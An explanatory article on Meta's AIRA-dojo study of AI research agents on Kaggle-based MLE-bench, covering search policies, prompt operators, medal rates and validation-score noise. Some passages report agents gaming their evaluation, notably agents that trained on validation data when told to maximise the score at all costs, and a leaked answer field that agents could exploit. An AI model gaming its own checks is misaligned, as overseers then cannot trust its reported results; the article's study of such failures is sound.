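# Meta's AIRA-dojo study of search-based machine learning research agents (2025)

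## Kaggle competitions as a test of AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that writes machine learning code, runs it, and uses the result to revise the code and raise a score. Many of these agents search by keeping a collection of candidate programs and building new ones from some of them. In July 2025, a team from FAIR (Meta's AI research laboratory), University College London and Örebro University in Sweden released *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how such agents should search and which part of an agent is responsible for its score. The team revised the paper in November and published it in the main track of that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

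Earlier work could not show which parts of an agent improved its results, because each new agent changed several at once. AIDE, the strongest published agent when the team began, had its own rule for choosing which program to work on, its own prompts for rewriting programs and its own way of running them. Toledo and colleagues varied these parts separately. Their best combination won a medal in 47.7% of attempts at 22 competitions from the website Kaggle, against 39.6% for the baseline. At 20 attempts per competition, the number the team used for most of its agents, the difference is about 36 medals in 440 attempts.

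### MLE-bench

On Kaggle, an organiser posts a dataset and a prediction task, entrants submit predictions, and a leaderboard ranks them. On 10 October 2024, OpenAI released MLE-bench, an offline test for agents built from 75 finished competitions. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those that Kaggle's users had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for tasks that resemble current engineering work and that a computer can grade without Kaggle's help. By August 2026 the benchmark had become the field's "de facto evaluation protocol", according to *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper on a later agent.

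The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. Bronze goes to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 places in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more. Beating two thirds of the field is therefore enough for bronze among 300 teams, but among 3,000 an entry has to beat about 90%. An entry that misses bronze by one place counts the same as a program that crashed.

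Each attempt lasts at most 24 hours, while human entrants often had weeks or months. The agent can use a local server to check the format of its submission file, but the server gives no score. The agent can therefore measure its progress only by running tests on its training data.

Kaggle seldom publishes the answers to its test sets, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new hidden test set from the public training data, typically 10% of it, and checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new versions. The new test sets vary a lot in size. For a competition on cleaning up scanned documents, they held back a fifth of the 144 training images, so about 29 images decide the medal. For one on New York taxi fares, they held back 9,914 trips from a training set of 55 million. Because the test sets differ from Kaggle's, agents' scores are only roughly comparable with the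 human leaderboard. Agents also have newer tools than people who competed in, say, 2013.

The best pairing that Chan and colleagues reported at the launch, OpenAI's model o1-preview inside AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts across all 75 competitions. Later agents have scored far higher. More relevant to the Meta study, Chan and colleagues also tested one model, GPT-4o, in three different harnesses, the programs that prompt the model, run its code and organise the search. AIDE won medals in 8.7% of attempts, the general-purpose harness OpenHands in 4.4%, and MLAB in 0.8%. OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the whole day, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until the time ran out.

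### The Lite subset and its defects

A full pass over MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so OpenAI also recommends a smaller subset, MLE-bench Lite. It consists of the 22 competitions for which the benchmark team estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. In one, entrants build a program that spots cacti in aerial photographs. In another, the program must identify which of three writers wrote each of a set of sentences from horror fiction.

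Toledo and colleagues ran their main experiments on Lite so that they could repeat each task more often. The same agent may win a medal on a task in one run and fail in the next, so with few repetitions (seeds) the ranking of agents can change by chance. Three seeds on all 75 competitions make 225 runs, while ten seeds on the 22 Lite competitions make 220. The Lite design therefore measures performance on each task much more reliably with nearly the same number of runs. The team recommends at least ten seeds, preferably 20. However, results on Lite cover only the easiest third of the benchmark, and each competition accounts for 1/22 of the total, or about 4.5 percentage points of medal rate.

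Because each task carries that much weight, faulty tasks can distort the overall score, and OpenAI acknowledges several. In *random-acts-of-pizza*, the agent must predict whether a request for a free pizza on the website Reddit succeeded. The data include the name of the person who gave the pizza, where known, which reveals the answer and makes a perfect score easy to get. OpenAI thinks the task should be removed. On three other Lite competitions, two with synthetic tables and one on toxic comments, the top and median leaderboard scores barely differ, so a tiny change in the predictions can move an entry from the middle of the field to a medal or back. OpenAI has postponed repairs until a second version of the benchmark because changing the tasks now would invalidate the results already on its leaderboard.

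All the agents in the Meta study faced the same faulty tasks, so the faults distort the agents' medal rates more than the differences between them. But an agent that happens to use the leaking field on every run still gains up to 4.5 points over one that never does, which is more than half of the study's headline improvement of 8.1 points.

Models may also have read the competitions and many of the winning solutions in training, since these are public. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 task descriptions to hide their origins and ran GPT-4o again. Its medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is decent evidence about GPT-4o but weak evidence about DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, the models in the Meta study. Toledo and colleagues list this contamination among their limitations.

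Kaggle competitions also differ from real AI research in that they provide a clear problem statement, clean data and a metric. Chan and colleagues point out that in research the problem may be unclear, and that finding the data and the metric is part of the work. A medal rate therefore measures skill at improving a program against a target that someone else has set.

### An agent in five parts

To compare agents piece by piece, Toledo and colleagues needed a description that fits all of them. They treat a run as a growing graph. Each node is a program, each arrow records that the agent made one program out of another, and the starting point is usually an empty program. Five choices then define the agent:

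- The *fitness function* gives each program a score, nominally between 0 and 1. The program's true quality is out of the agent's sight, so this is a stand-in.
- The *selection policy* picks the program or programs to work on next. It is the core of what the study calls the search policy.
- The *operator set* contains the steps that turn existing programs into a new one, such as drafting, debugging, improving, or combining two programs. In this study nearly all of them are prompts to a language model, but the definition would allow a hand-written rule or a complete agent in the same place.
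- The *operator policy* decides which of those steps to apply to the chosen program.
- The *termination rule* stops the run, here when the time is up or the number of programs reaches a cap.

*ScienceFlow* credits the study with unifying the description of these agents, which lets an experimenter change the selection policy while keeping the prompts, or change the prompts while keeping the policy. The two are not fully independent. Evolutionary search, for example, combines pairs of programs from a population, so it needs a combining operator that a policy working on one program at a time would not use.

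### One run of AIDE

Weco AI, a company, released the agent AIDE in April 2024. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) presents machine learning engineering as a search for the script with the highest score, such as accuracy on validation data. Because each script is scored independently, the agent doesn't need to give the model the whole history of the run. It stores the scripts in a tree and shows the model one at a time, with a short summary of the rest.

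In the competition on horror writers, AIDE gives the model the task description and a brief preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names, and asks for a draft. The model replies with a plan of a few sentences and a single Python script that trains a classifier, evaluates it and writes predictions for the test sentences to a file. AIDE repeats the request until it has a preset number of drafts. Each prompt includes the summary of earlier attempts, so if one draft counts words, the next might fine-tune a neural network.

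In the Meta study, every script must evaluate its own model by five-fold cross-validation. The script divides the training sentences into five equal parts, trains a model on four of them and scores it on the fifth. It does this five times, leaving out a different part each time. The average of the five scores is the script's fitness, or validation score. A second language model (GPT-4o in the Meta experiments) reads the program's output, extracts the score and notes whether the run failed.

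Some drafts will crash. AIDE then shows the model the script and the error message and asks for a repair that keeps the general approach. Under the settings that Toledo and colleagues copied from MLE-bench, broken scripts take precedence over working ones, up to a limit on the number of successive repairs. Once no repairable script is left, the agent turns to the best one:

v* = argmax F(v)

Here *F(v)* is the validation score of script *v*, and the maximum is over all scripts so far. The model must propose exactly one change to *v\**, such as a different optimiser or an extra feature, so that any difference in score can be traced to that change. If the new script scores higher, the agent improves it next, and if it scores lower, the agent goes back to *v\** and asks for a different change. At the end of the run, AIDE submits the script with the highest validation score.

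*Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a paper on tools for inspecting such runs, describes the scripts from one run, 30 in its experiments, as a forest with a separate tree growing from each draft. Most of the scripts probably belong to one tree, because AIDE's search is greedy. It always works on the best-scoring candidate, so a working draft that starts slightly behind is not developed further while the leader stays ahead. On a set of harder AI research tasks, AIDE with o1-preview was ahead of human experts over the first six hours, but the experts later caught up. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the greedy rule, which can get stuck on a locally good solution. Toledo and colleagues tested that explanation by combining AIDE's operators with other search policies.

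### The AIRA-dojo environment

The team built the AIRA-dojo software for these experiments and released it with the paper. An agent in AIRA-dojo works through a Jupyter notebook, a tool that runs Python code and returns the output. The agent can read and write files, use the command line and install packages, and it receives error messages and running times. In early experiments, agents sometimes broke their own Python installation, so each run starts from a fresh copy of the same system. The copy runs in an isolated container, where the agent has nearly full control but cannot damage anything outside it. The team chose Apptainer to run the containers because most research clusters do not support the more common Docker, which needs administrator rights.

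Each agent had one Nvidia H200 GPU, 24 processor cores and 100 GB of memory. It could use the internet only to fetch software packages and pretrained models. Agents had 24 hours in total, as in MLE-bench, but a single execution could last at most four hours, compared with nine in MLE-bench. In preliminary runs, the shorter limit did not reduce performance, and the agents finished more working scripts. Giving each agent one GPU keeps the comparison with MLE-bench fair but limits how much an agent can try in a day. *AIRA₂* (2026), Meta's follow-up, identifies single-GPU execution as a bottleneck.

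Meta ran up to 1,000 agents in parallel for as long as 120 hours, according to the documentation in its public code repository, facebookresearch's *aira-dojo*. Hardware failures are routine at that scale. Toledo and colleagues give the example of ten experiments, each running 100 agents for 24 hours. That amounts to 24,000 hours of computing on machines that fail about once every 1,000 hours, so one should expect about two dozen interruptions. Each would lose up to a day of search without saved intermediate states, so AIRA-dojo saves checkpoints from which a run can resume.

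Relying on a language model hosted on someone else's servers can also disrupt the experiments. Commercial providers limit how many requests a customer may send, and their services slow down under load, which leaves an agent less time to search within its 24-hour limit. The team ran DeepSeek R1, whose weights are public, on its own machines, but had to restrict the number of parallel runs with o3. It also planned to test o1-preview, the model behind the original MLE-bench record, but OpenAI withdrew the model after the team had finished testing only one agent with it.

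AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 45.9% of Lite attempts inside AIRA-dojo, against 35.2% in OpenAI's original results. This increase of 10.7 percentage points is larger than the study's headline gain. Toledo and colleagues attribute it to the environment, but the GPU, the limit per execution and the implementation of AIDE all changed together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Extra hardware made little difference in Chan and colleagues' tests of AIDE with GPT-4o, where the medal rate was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. In the logs they read, however, the agent never tried to use the second GPU, and a stronger model on a much larger card might behave differently. The study's headline comparison does not have this problem, because the baseline and the new agents all ran inside AIRA-dojo.

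## Which part of the agent limited its score

Toledo and colleagues ran every agent in the same environment, so they could change one part of AIDE at a time. They started with the search policy. Jiang and colleagues had suspected that greedy search limited AIDE's score. If so, a policy that spends some of its time on less promising programs should win more medals with the same prompts.

The team chose evolutionary search and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) as replacements. In MCTS, a single setting controls how readily the agent leaves the leading branch.

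### Two alternatives to greedy search

MCTS keeps two numbers for every program *v* in the tree: *N(v)*, the number of visits, and *Q(v)*, the average validation score of the program and its descendants. Each round starts at the root, the empty program, and works down the tree. At a program *u*, the agent moves to the child with the highest UCT value ("upper confidence bound for trees"):

UCT(v) = Q(v) + c × √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

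The first term favours branches that have scored well. The second is large for a child that has had few visits compared with its parent, and the exploration constant *c* sets how much this counts. (The paper also adds a small constant to *N(v)*.)

Suppose *u* has had 10 visits and *c* is 0.25. Child A has an average score of 0.80 after 6 visits, and child B has 0.70 after 2 visits.

A: 0.80 + 0.25 × √(2.303 / 6) ≈ 0.955

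B: 0.70 + 0.25 × √(2.303 / 2) ≈ 0.968

The agent moves to B, although A has the better average. With *c* = 0 it would move to A.

When the agent reaches a program without children, it applies an operator several times to create them and tries to repair any that crash. It then updates the averages and visit counts back up to the root. If one new program under B scores 0.60, B's average drops to about 0.667 and its visits rise to 3. B's UCT value is now about 0.89, compared with 0.96 for A, so the agent chooses A in the next round. Meta's version uses the validation score as the value of a new program, whereas textbook MCTS estimates the value of a new position by simulating what follows.

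Competitions use different metrics, so the team rescales the scores within each run so that the worst so far becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The same value of *c* can then be used whether the metric is an accuracy or an error in dollars. As a side effect, if three scripts have accuracies of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.92, the two good ones end up at about 0.98 and 1, and the choice between them depends largely on their visit counts.

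The evolutionary agent keeps a fixed-size population of programs. It picks parents with probability proportional to their rescaled scores, so a program at 0.9 is three times as likely to be picked as one at 0.3. With a fixed probability, it asks the model to improve one parent. Otherwise it asks the model to combine the best of two parents into a new program, a step called crossover. It tries to repair broken parents before using them. Each generation produces five new programs, which replace the weakest members of the population.

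With AIDE's operators, replacing its greedy search with MCTS or evolutionary search did not help. The team ran MCTS with *c* at 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and the medal rates differed only marginally. Even at *c* = 0, MCTS ranks branches by their average score, while AIDE's greedy rule picks the single best script, so the similar results came from quite different ways of using the same 24 hours. The team also removed AIDE's memory, the summary of earlier attempts in the prompts, and the medal rate hardly changed.

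Toledo and colleagues concluded that the operators were the bottleneck, and *ScienceFlow* repeats that conclusion. The argument is that a search policy can only choose among programs the operators produced. If the improvement prompt yields the same sort of small change on every branch, the agent's choice of branch matters little.

But the null result alone doesn't show that the operators limited the score. Perhaps 24 hours is too short for exploration to help, or the validation scores are too noisy to guide any policy. In discussing scaling, the team writes that the environment, the evaluation signal, the operators, and the policy can each limit an agent's performance. To show that the operators were the limit, the team had to change them and see whether the medal rate rose.

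### The new operators

The new set, called the AIRA operators, keeps AIDE's basic steps of drafting, debugging and improving, and adds crossover for the evolutionary agent. The main changes are to the instructions in the prompts and the information included with them.

AIRA's prompts call for more ambitious ideas as a program gains children. They call for a minimal idea when the program has fewer than two children, a moderate one when it has two or three, and an advanced one when it has five or more. The published formula omits the case of four. For an improvement, "minimal" means a low-risk change such as a different hyperparameter, while "advanced" can mean combining several models or fine-tuning a specialised one. All drafts descend from the empty program, so the first drafts are simple baselines and later ones can be more elaborate. AIDE's improvement prompt, by contrast, always calls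 for exactly one measurable change.

The second change is to the agent's memory. AIDE gives the model a summary of all earlier attempts, while the new operators include only those that started from the same program. When the model is improving a script, the prompt lists the improvements already tried on that script and instructs the model to propose a different one. The team wanted to keep the prompts short and stop the model from producing near-copies of one idea. For debugging, the prompt includes the whole chain of earlier repairs to the broken script, so that the model doesn't keep undoing and redoing the same fixes.

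Third, the prompts tell reasoning models to think through the problem before they answer. The software removes this reasoning from the answer, so it never enters the memory. On average, the models generated about twice as many tokens with the new operators.

The first change probably makes greedy search less narrow than it sounds. A greedy agent keeps returning to the leading script until an attempt beats it. Each failed attempt adds a child to that script, and after a few of them the prompt starts to include instructions for bolder changes. The operator therefore provides some of the exploration that MCTS gets from its selection rule, whatever the search policy.

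### Medal rates after 24 hours

The team ran the DeepSeek R1 agents 20 times on each of the 22 Lite competitions and the o3 agents 10 times. The table shows the main results and those for AIDE with o1-preview.

| Agent | Backbone | Any medal | Gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, OpenAI's published runs | o1-preview | 35.2% | – |
| AIDE in AIRA-dojo | o1-preview | 45.9% | – |
| AIDE in AIRA-dojo | DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% | – |
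| New operators, greedy search | DeepSeek R1 | 45.5% | 27% |
| New operators, MCTS | DeepSeek R1 | about 47% | 25.7% |
| New operators, greedy search | o3 | 47.7% | about 28.7% |
| New operators, MCTS | o3 | close to greedy | 30.9% |

The best evidence for the new operators comes from comparing the two greedy agents that use R1 as their backbone. They also share an environment and a search policy, and the medal rate rises from 39.8% to 45.5% with the new operators, a difference of about 25 medals in 440 attempts.

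This comparison tests the whole set of operators at once, so it can't show which change helped. The extra reasoning is an obvious candidate, even though generating the tokens uses up some of the same 24 hours, but it might have helped AIDE's old prompts just as much. The new memory looks like a weaker candidate, because removing AIDE's memory made so little difference. It could still matter if the old summary helped in some ways and cluttered the prompt in others.

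The abstract, even in the revised version, gives the baseline as 39.6%, while the main text gives 39.8%, a trivial difference. The source of the abstract's top score, 47.7%, is less clear. The main text attributes the record to MCTS with R1, at 47%, but an appendix gives 47.7% as the original score of the greedy agent with o3. If the abstract's figure refers to that agent, the study's best result came from AIDE's own search policy with new operators, and some of the 8.1-point gain may be due to the change of model.

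The results offer little evidence that MCTS is better than greedy search. With R1, MCTS beats greedy search by about 1.5 points on medals of any colour, ties with it at about 36.5% on silver or better, and loses on gold. With o3, the two are close on medals overall and MCTS leads by 2.2 points on gold. The ranking also depends on how long the agents run. With R1, greedy search and MCTS clearly differed after three hours, all the agents were level by the tenth hour, and they separated again only after about 19 hours. *FML-bench* (2026), a later test on 18 other research tasks, likewise found that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search.

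Toledo and colleagues describe the interplay of search policy and operators as critical to high performance. If so, changing the policy should affect the medal rate clearly more with the new operators than with the old ones. The change made a marginal difference with the old operators and a difference of about 1.5 points with the new ones.

### How many repetitions a comparison needs

The result of a single attempt depends heavily on luck. Chan and colleagues found that, on the full benchmark, the medal rate of AIDE with o1-preview roughly doubled, to 34.1%, when they counted the best of eight attempts at each competition.

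Toledo and colleagues used the results of their 20 seeds to work out which rankings could plausibly have emerged from fewer. With fewer seeds, the same agents could swap places, so the team recommends using ten to 20. They also recommend confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which involves repeatedly drawing runs at random, with replacement, from those on each competition and recomputing the overall medal rate to see how much it varies.

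One can get a rough idea of the sizes involved from the per-competition results of a later run of the greedy agent with o3. Over 20 attempts each, the agent always won a medal on two of the Lite competitions, never on five, and sometimes on the other 15. If each attempt is an independent draw with those odds, the standard error of the overall medal rate is about 1.6 points, close to the 1.5 that the team reports. For the difference between two such agents, the 95% margin of error would be:

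| Seeds per competition | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | about ±11.5 points |
| 10 | about ±6.3 points |
| 20 | about ±4.5 points |

By this estimate, the 5.7-point gain from the new operators is probably real, though a study with three seeds, the minimum that OpenAI suggests, could easily have missed it. The 1.5-point advantage of MCTS is well within the noise even at 20 seeds. Cutting the margin of error to 1.5 points would take around 175 seeds, or nearly 4,000 day-long runs per agent. The estimate also doesn't account for the choice of competitions, and a different agent might score best on another set of 22.

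The same arithmetic applies to the first experiment. The team found only marginal differences between search policies with AIDE's operators, which rules out a large benefit from exploration but not a benefit of two or three points.

### Environment, backbone and a rival agent

AIDE with o1-preview gained almost twice as much in medal rate from moving into AIRA-dojo as the new operators added. The old operators with o1-preview also did as well as the new ones with R1. The study's best 24-hour agent leads this version of AIDE by 1.8 points, not 8.1. The backbone models differ, so this isn't a fair test of the operators, but it is relevant to the claim of a new record. Oddly, o1-preview also beat the newer o3 inside AIDE. The team never ran o1-preview with the new operators, so nobody knows whether they would have improved its score further.

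Hardware may explain part of AIDE's jump, since OpenAI had used an Nvidia A10 with 24 GB of memory, a far weaker card than Meta's. But OpenAI's agents had 50% more processor cores and more than four times as much main memory.

Evidence from outside Meta suggests that software alone can make a difference of this size. *R&D-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, May 2025) describes a Microsoft agent that splits the work between two roles. A "researcher" proposes ideas based on earlier scores, and a "developer" turns them into code, debugging on a small sample of the data before running on all of it. With o1-preview, the agent won medals in 48.2% of attempts on Lite. Microsoft's comparison lists the published AIDE runs with the same model at 34.3%, slightly below the figure Meta uses. Microsoft ran its agent on a single V100, an older card than the A10, so a better GPU can't explain the 14-point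 gap.

A second version, with o3 as the researcher and GPT-4.1 as the developer, reached 51.5%. Yang and colleagues then tried a broader search with the same two models. It ran two separate lines of work for up to 11 hours each, with the second informed by the failures of the first, and had a final two hours to merge them. This version scored 50.5% on Lite, so here too a more elaborate search brought no visible gain. Much of what distinguishes the Microsoft agent from AIDE is in what the Meta study calls operators, which fits the Meta team's conclusion that AIDE's operators were its weakness.

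It fits less well with the claim of state-of-the-art performance, since both Microsoft figures are higher than 47.7%. Toledo and colleagues reply that their results fall within the standard deviations Microsoft reported (2.5 points for the first version and 6.2 for the second) and that Microsoft used at most six seeds. That is a reasonable argument for treating the agents' performance as equal.

After the main experiments, the team reran the greedy agent with o3 on all 75 competitions, using 20 seeds. They used high reasoning effort and improved the infrastructure, for example by caching pretrained models so that rate limits would not block downloads. The medal rate on Lite rose from 47.7% to 55.0%. This 7.3-point gain is larger than the gain from the new operators, and the team attributes it to the extra reasoning and better infrastructure, not to a new search policy. The leak in *random-acts-of-pizza*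 doesn't seem to have contributed, since the agent won a medal there in 40% of attempts but never a gold, which perfect predictions should have earned.

The agent won medals in 31.6% of attempts on the full benchmark, compared with 16.9% for the published AIDE runs. The improvement was proportionally largest on the harder competitions, from 8.8% to 22.0% on those of medium complexity and from 10.0% to 21.7% on the most complex. Both agents used a greedy search policy, but the newer one had new operators, a different model, more reasoning, a stronger GPU and better infrastructure.

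## Validation scores that misled the search

Every search policy in the study relied on validation scores, but medals depended on test scores. Toledo and colleagues call the difference between the two the generalization gap, and in their second experiment they measured how many medals the agents lost because of it.

The researchers first plotted, over 24 hours, the medal rate that AIDE's validation scores would have earned and the rate it actually earned. The validation-based rate kept rising, while the actual rate levelled off and fell slightly. The gap was smaller for the agents with the new operators.

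Two such curves can diverge for harmless reasons, such as harder hidden cases. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, warns against treating a raw gap as evidence of overfitting. The oracle experiment described below is better evidence because it compares medal rates on the same test sets.

### Why lucky candidates win

In an invented example, an agent has written 21 scripts. Twenty have a true accuracy of 80% and one has 81%. Each validation score differs from the true accuracy by a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The better script gets the top score only about 22% of the time, because random error usually lifts at least one of the other 20 scores above it. The top score averages about 82%, which is higher than any script's true accuracy. The better script is among the top three about 45% of the time.

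In the Meta study, averaging over five folds reduces this kind of error but doesn't remove it. The prompts include an instruction to keep the evaluation consistent, but each new script contains its own evaluation code and may divide the data differently. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that such validation scores predict test performance with only 72.2% accuracy.

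The problem is older than language-model agents. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites work from 2010 which found that choosing models by noisy scores, such as cross-validation, can cause overfitting as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

### Choosing by the test score

Toledo and colleagues ran the R1 agents under three conditions. In the standard one, validation scores guided the search and determined which script the agent submitted. In the second, validation scores still guided the search, but the researchers picked the final script by its test score (oracle selection). In the third, test scores guided the search and determined the final script.

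| Agent | Gain in medal rate from using test scores throughout | Share of that gain from the final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| New operators, MCTS | 9.4 points | all |
| New operators, evolutionary search | 12.4 points | all |
| New operators, greedy search | 15 points | more than 60% |
| AIDE | 16.6 points | more than 60% |

Using test scores only to choose the final script raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. For MCTS and evolutionary search, this worked as well as using test scores throughout. Those agents had found good scripts using validation scores, and lost performance mostly by submitting the wrong one at the end. The greedy agents also lost some performance during the search, probably because a single lucky score can keep a greedy agent working on the wrong script for hours.

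The team also took the three scripts with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test set. This added about 10 points, nearly as much as choosing the best test performer from the whole run. Scripts picked at random did worse, so the validation scores were useful. They were accurate enough to put a strong script near the top of the list, but often not first.

No real agent can use oracle selection, since it requires the test answers. The figures also overstate what a perfect judge of scripts could achieve, because test scores depend partly on luck. Oracle selection favours scripts that happen to do well on these test examples, and the same examples then determine the medal. On the document-cleaning task, with about 29 test images, this bias could be substantial. The top-three result has the same bias, since it takes the best of three test scores. The 9 to 13 points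 are therefore an upper limit on what better final selection could add.

Even so, the ceiling is high compared with the 5.7 points that the new operators added, or the roughly 1.5 points that MCTS added over greedy search. Adding the gains in the table to the 24-hour results gives about 60% for greedy search with the new operators and about 56% for both MCTS and AIDE. Guided by test scores, greedy search would therefore lead MCTS, and AIDE with its old operators would match MCTS with the new ones. These differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that noisy scores had some effect on the agents' ranking in the first experiment.

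### Runs of 90 hours

More time may not help an agent that is misled by its validation scores. Toledo and colleagues repeated the baseline experiments with ten seeds per competition and let the agents run for 90 hours. AIDE levelled off. Greedy search and MCTS with the new operators both improved at a similar pace until about 50 hours, when MCTS began to decline. The greedy agent peaked later at about 53%, roughly six points above the best 24-hour result, and then also declined. Validation scores kept rising, and the gap between validation and test scores for both agents eventually grew as large as AIDE's.

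The team described this as overfitting, which usually means that a model, or here a whole search, has adapted to peculiarities of the data used to judge it. Choosing among noisy scores can produce the same pattern without such adaptation. Suppose the agent in the invented example writes another 180 scripts, all with a true accuracy of 80%. The top validation score rises on average from about 82.0% to 82.8%, but the agent's submissions get slightly worse because its chance of submitting the better script falls from 22% to 5%.

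Similarly, the 53% peak probably overstates the agent's performance a little because it is the highest point on a fluctuating curve.

### Scoring outside the agent

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, tested the noise explanation in *AIRA₂* with a new agent of that name, which they stopped from grading its own work. Before any run, they divide the labelled data at random, once per competition. The agent receives 80% of it, with the answers, for training. Another 10%, the search set, is for scoring candidates during the run, and the last 10% is only for choosing the final submission. The agent never sees the answers to either of these two sets. When it submits a program, the surrounding software runs the program in a separate container, scores it on the search set and returns only the score. The team calls this method Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

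With a fixed search set, every candidate is scored on the same examples, so if those examples happen to be easy, all the scores rise by similar amounts and the ranking changes little. When each script makes its own split, an easy split raises only that script's score.

Outside scoring also protects the search from bugs in the agent's evaluation code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one such bug from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. The agent's script stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function then returned an error of zero, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. No correctly scored script could beat that, so a greedy agent would have kept the broken script as its best for the rest of the run.

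The protocol leaves the agent with a fifth less data to train on, and the team did not retrain the final model on the full dataset. Someone also has to prepare the extra splits for each competition, although the team expects agents to be able to do this themselves.

To measure the benefit, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA₂ with and without the protocol on 30 MLE-bench competitions, mostly of medium difficulty. Without it, the agents reported their own scores from their own splits, as in the 2025 study. The results are percentile ranks, the average share of human leaderboard entries that the submission beats:

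| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hidden consistent evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives somewhat smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 points at 72 hours. The benefit is large on either set of figures, and only the agent with the protocol kept improving after the first day.

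Using a separate set for the final choice let the team check for memorisation. Scripts with the best scores on the search set kept improving on the test set as the run went on, whereas they should have got steadily worse if the search had adapted to the search set. Choosing the final script by the search set also worked almost as well as choosing it by the separate set. The team concluded that inconsistent evaluation, not memorisation, had caused the earlier decline. Oracle selection would still have added about four percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

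### Noise or overfitting

The memorisation check is convincing for AIRA₂ itself. It is less clear what the protocol fixed, because the comparison with and without it changed the splits, the visibility of the answers and the scoring code all at once. The separate final set seems to have contributed little. The protocol may also save time, since a script that no longer has to cross-validate can train one model instead of five.

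The results table also doesn't fit neatly with the explanation that lucky scores accumulate over a long search. If that were the cause, the protocol's benefit should grow with time, but it was already 16.5 points after three hours and no larger after 24 (although three hours on AIRA₂'s eight GPUs is as much computing as an agent in the 2025 study had in a day). At 24 hours, the two versions won gold medals at almost the same rate, 32.2% with the protocol and 30.7% without. An agent that was slightly worse on every task would probably have lost more golds. Much of the difference may come from runs that went badly wrong, for example because of a bug like the one in the chatbot competition. If so, reliable scoring code matters at least as much as consistent splits.

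Evidence from outside Meta supports the view that agents seldom overfit when they see only scores from a hidden set. Bertran and colleagues let Claude-based agents improve models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each, and found that validation results closely tracked results on data the agents never used. They also limited the feedback to a single bit, which told the agent only whether a new model beat the best so far. The agents did as well or slightly better. The statistical argument for why this works is that little feedback can lead to only a limited number of final models. If there are *M* possible final models and *n* validation examples, and each example's error lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of those models satisfies

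|validation error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

With 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can happen in roughly 14 million ways. The bound is then about 4.7 percentage points for 5,000 validation examples and about 15 for 500, so the guarantee is much weaker for small datasets. It also doesn't apply directly to AIRA₂, whose agents see full scores.

Agents can overfit under other conditions. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the agents often trained on that data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data. The agents in the 2025 study were somewhere in between, since they had the answers to their own validation examples but were not told to maximise the score at all costs.

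A very small validation set can also mislead a search. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used data from six models to look for a way to predict a model's score on a 107-task benchmark from only 32 of the tasks. Over 34 attempts, it cut the validation error from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Hambardzumyan and colleagues themselves warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

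The one outside test of a hidden split on MLE-bench found a much smaller benefit. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, had a coding agent make independent attempts at 29 competitions for 12 hours and submitted the attempt with the best validation score. Choosing by test score instead would have added 5.4 percentile points. With a fixed hidden split, it would have added 4.5 points, but the actual results were about a point lower than without the split, perhaps because the agent had less training data. The team cautions that the experiment was too small for strong conclusions. The attempts were also independent, so the scores affected only the final choice, whereas AIRA₂ uses them throughout a three-day search to decide what to work on.

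The same team's other results fit the idea that consistency matters. In 24-hour runs, the loss from imperfect selection was 6.8 points when each attempt designed its own validation split, but only 1.9 when a single long session produced all the candidates, presumably with one split. Brilliantov and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis but have not tested it.

The 2026 work changes the 2025 study's explanation more than its measurements. Toledo and colleagues had already attributed the gap partly to the limited size of the validation data, and they suggested submitting several scripts to guard against noise. Their finding that agents often submitted the wrong script still stands. The decline in the long runs now looks like a fault in how the agents scored their work, which better evaluation can largely fix, rather than an unavoidable effect of searching longer. But AIRA₂ differs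 from the earlier agents in its model, hardware and search method, so its results don't directly explain why MCTS declined after 50 hours.

The reinterpretation also weakens one conclusion of the first experiment. When more exploratory search policies failed to help, Toledo and colleagues attributed the failure to AIDE's operators. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say evaluation noise confounded that result.

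## What later tests show about automating AI research

By mid-April 2026, 16 entries stood above AIRA-dojo's on the MLE-bench leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain. That entry is the greedy agent's later run with o3. The table compares it with some of the others:

| Agent | Backbone | Lite | All 75 | Hours | Known leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | four models from three companies | 90.9% | 77.8% | 24 | yes |
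| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% | 62.7% | 24 | yes |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 61.3% | 12 | – |
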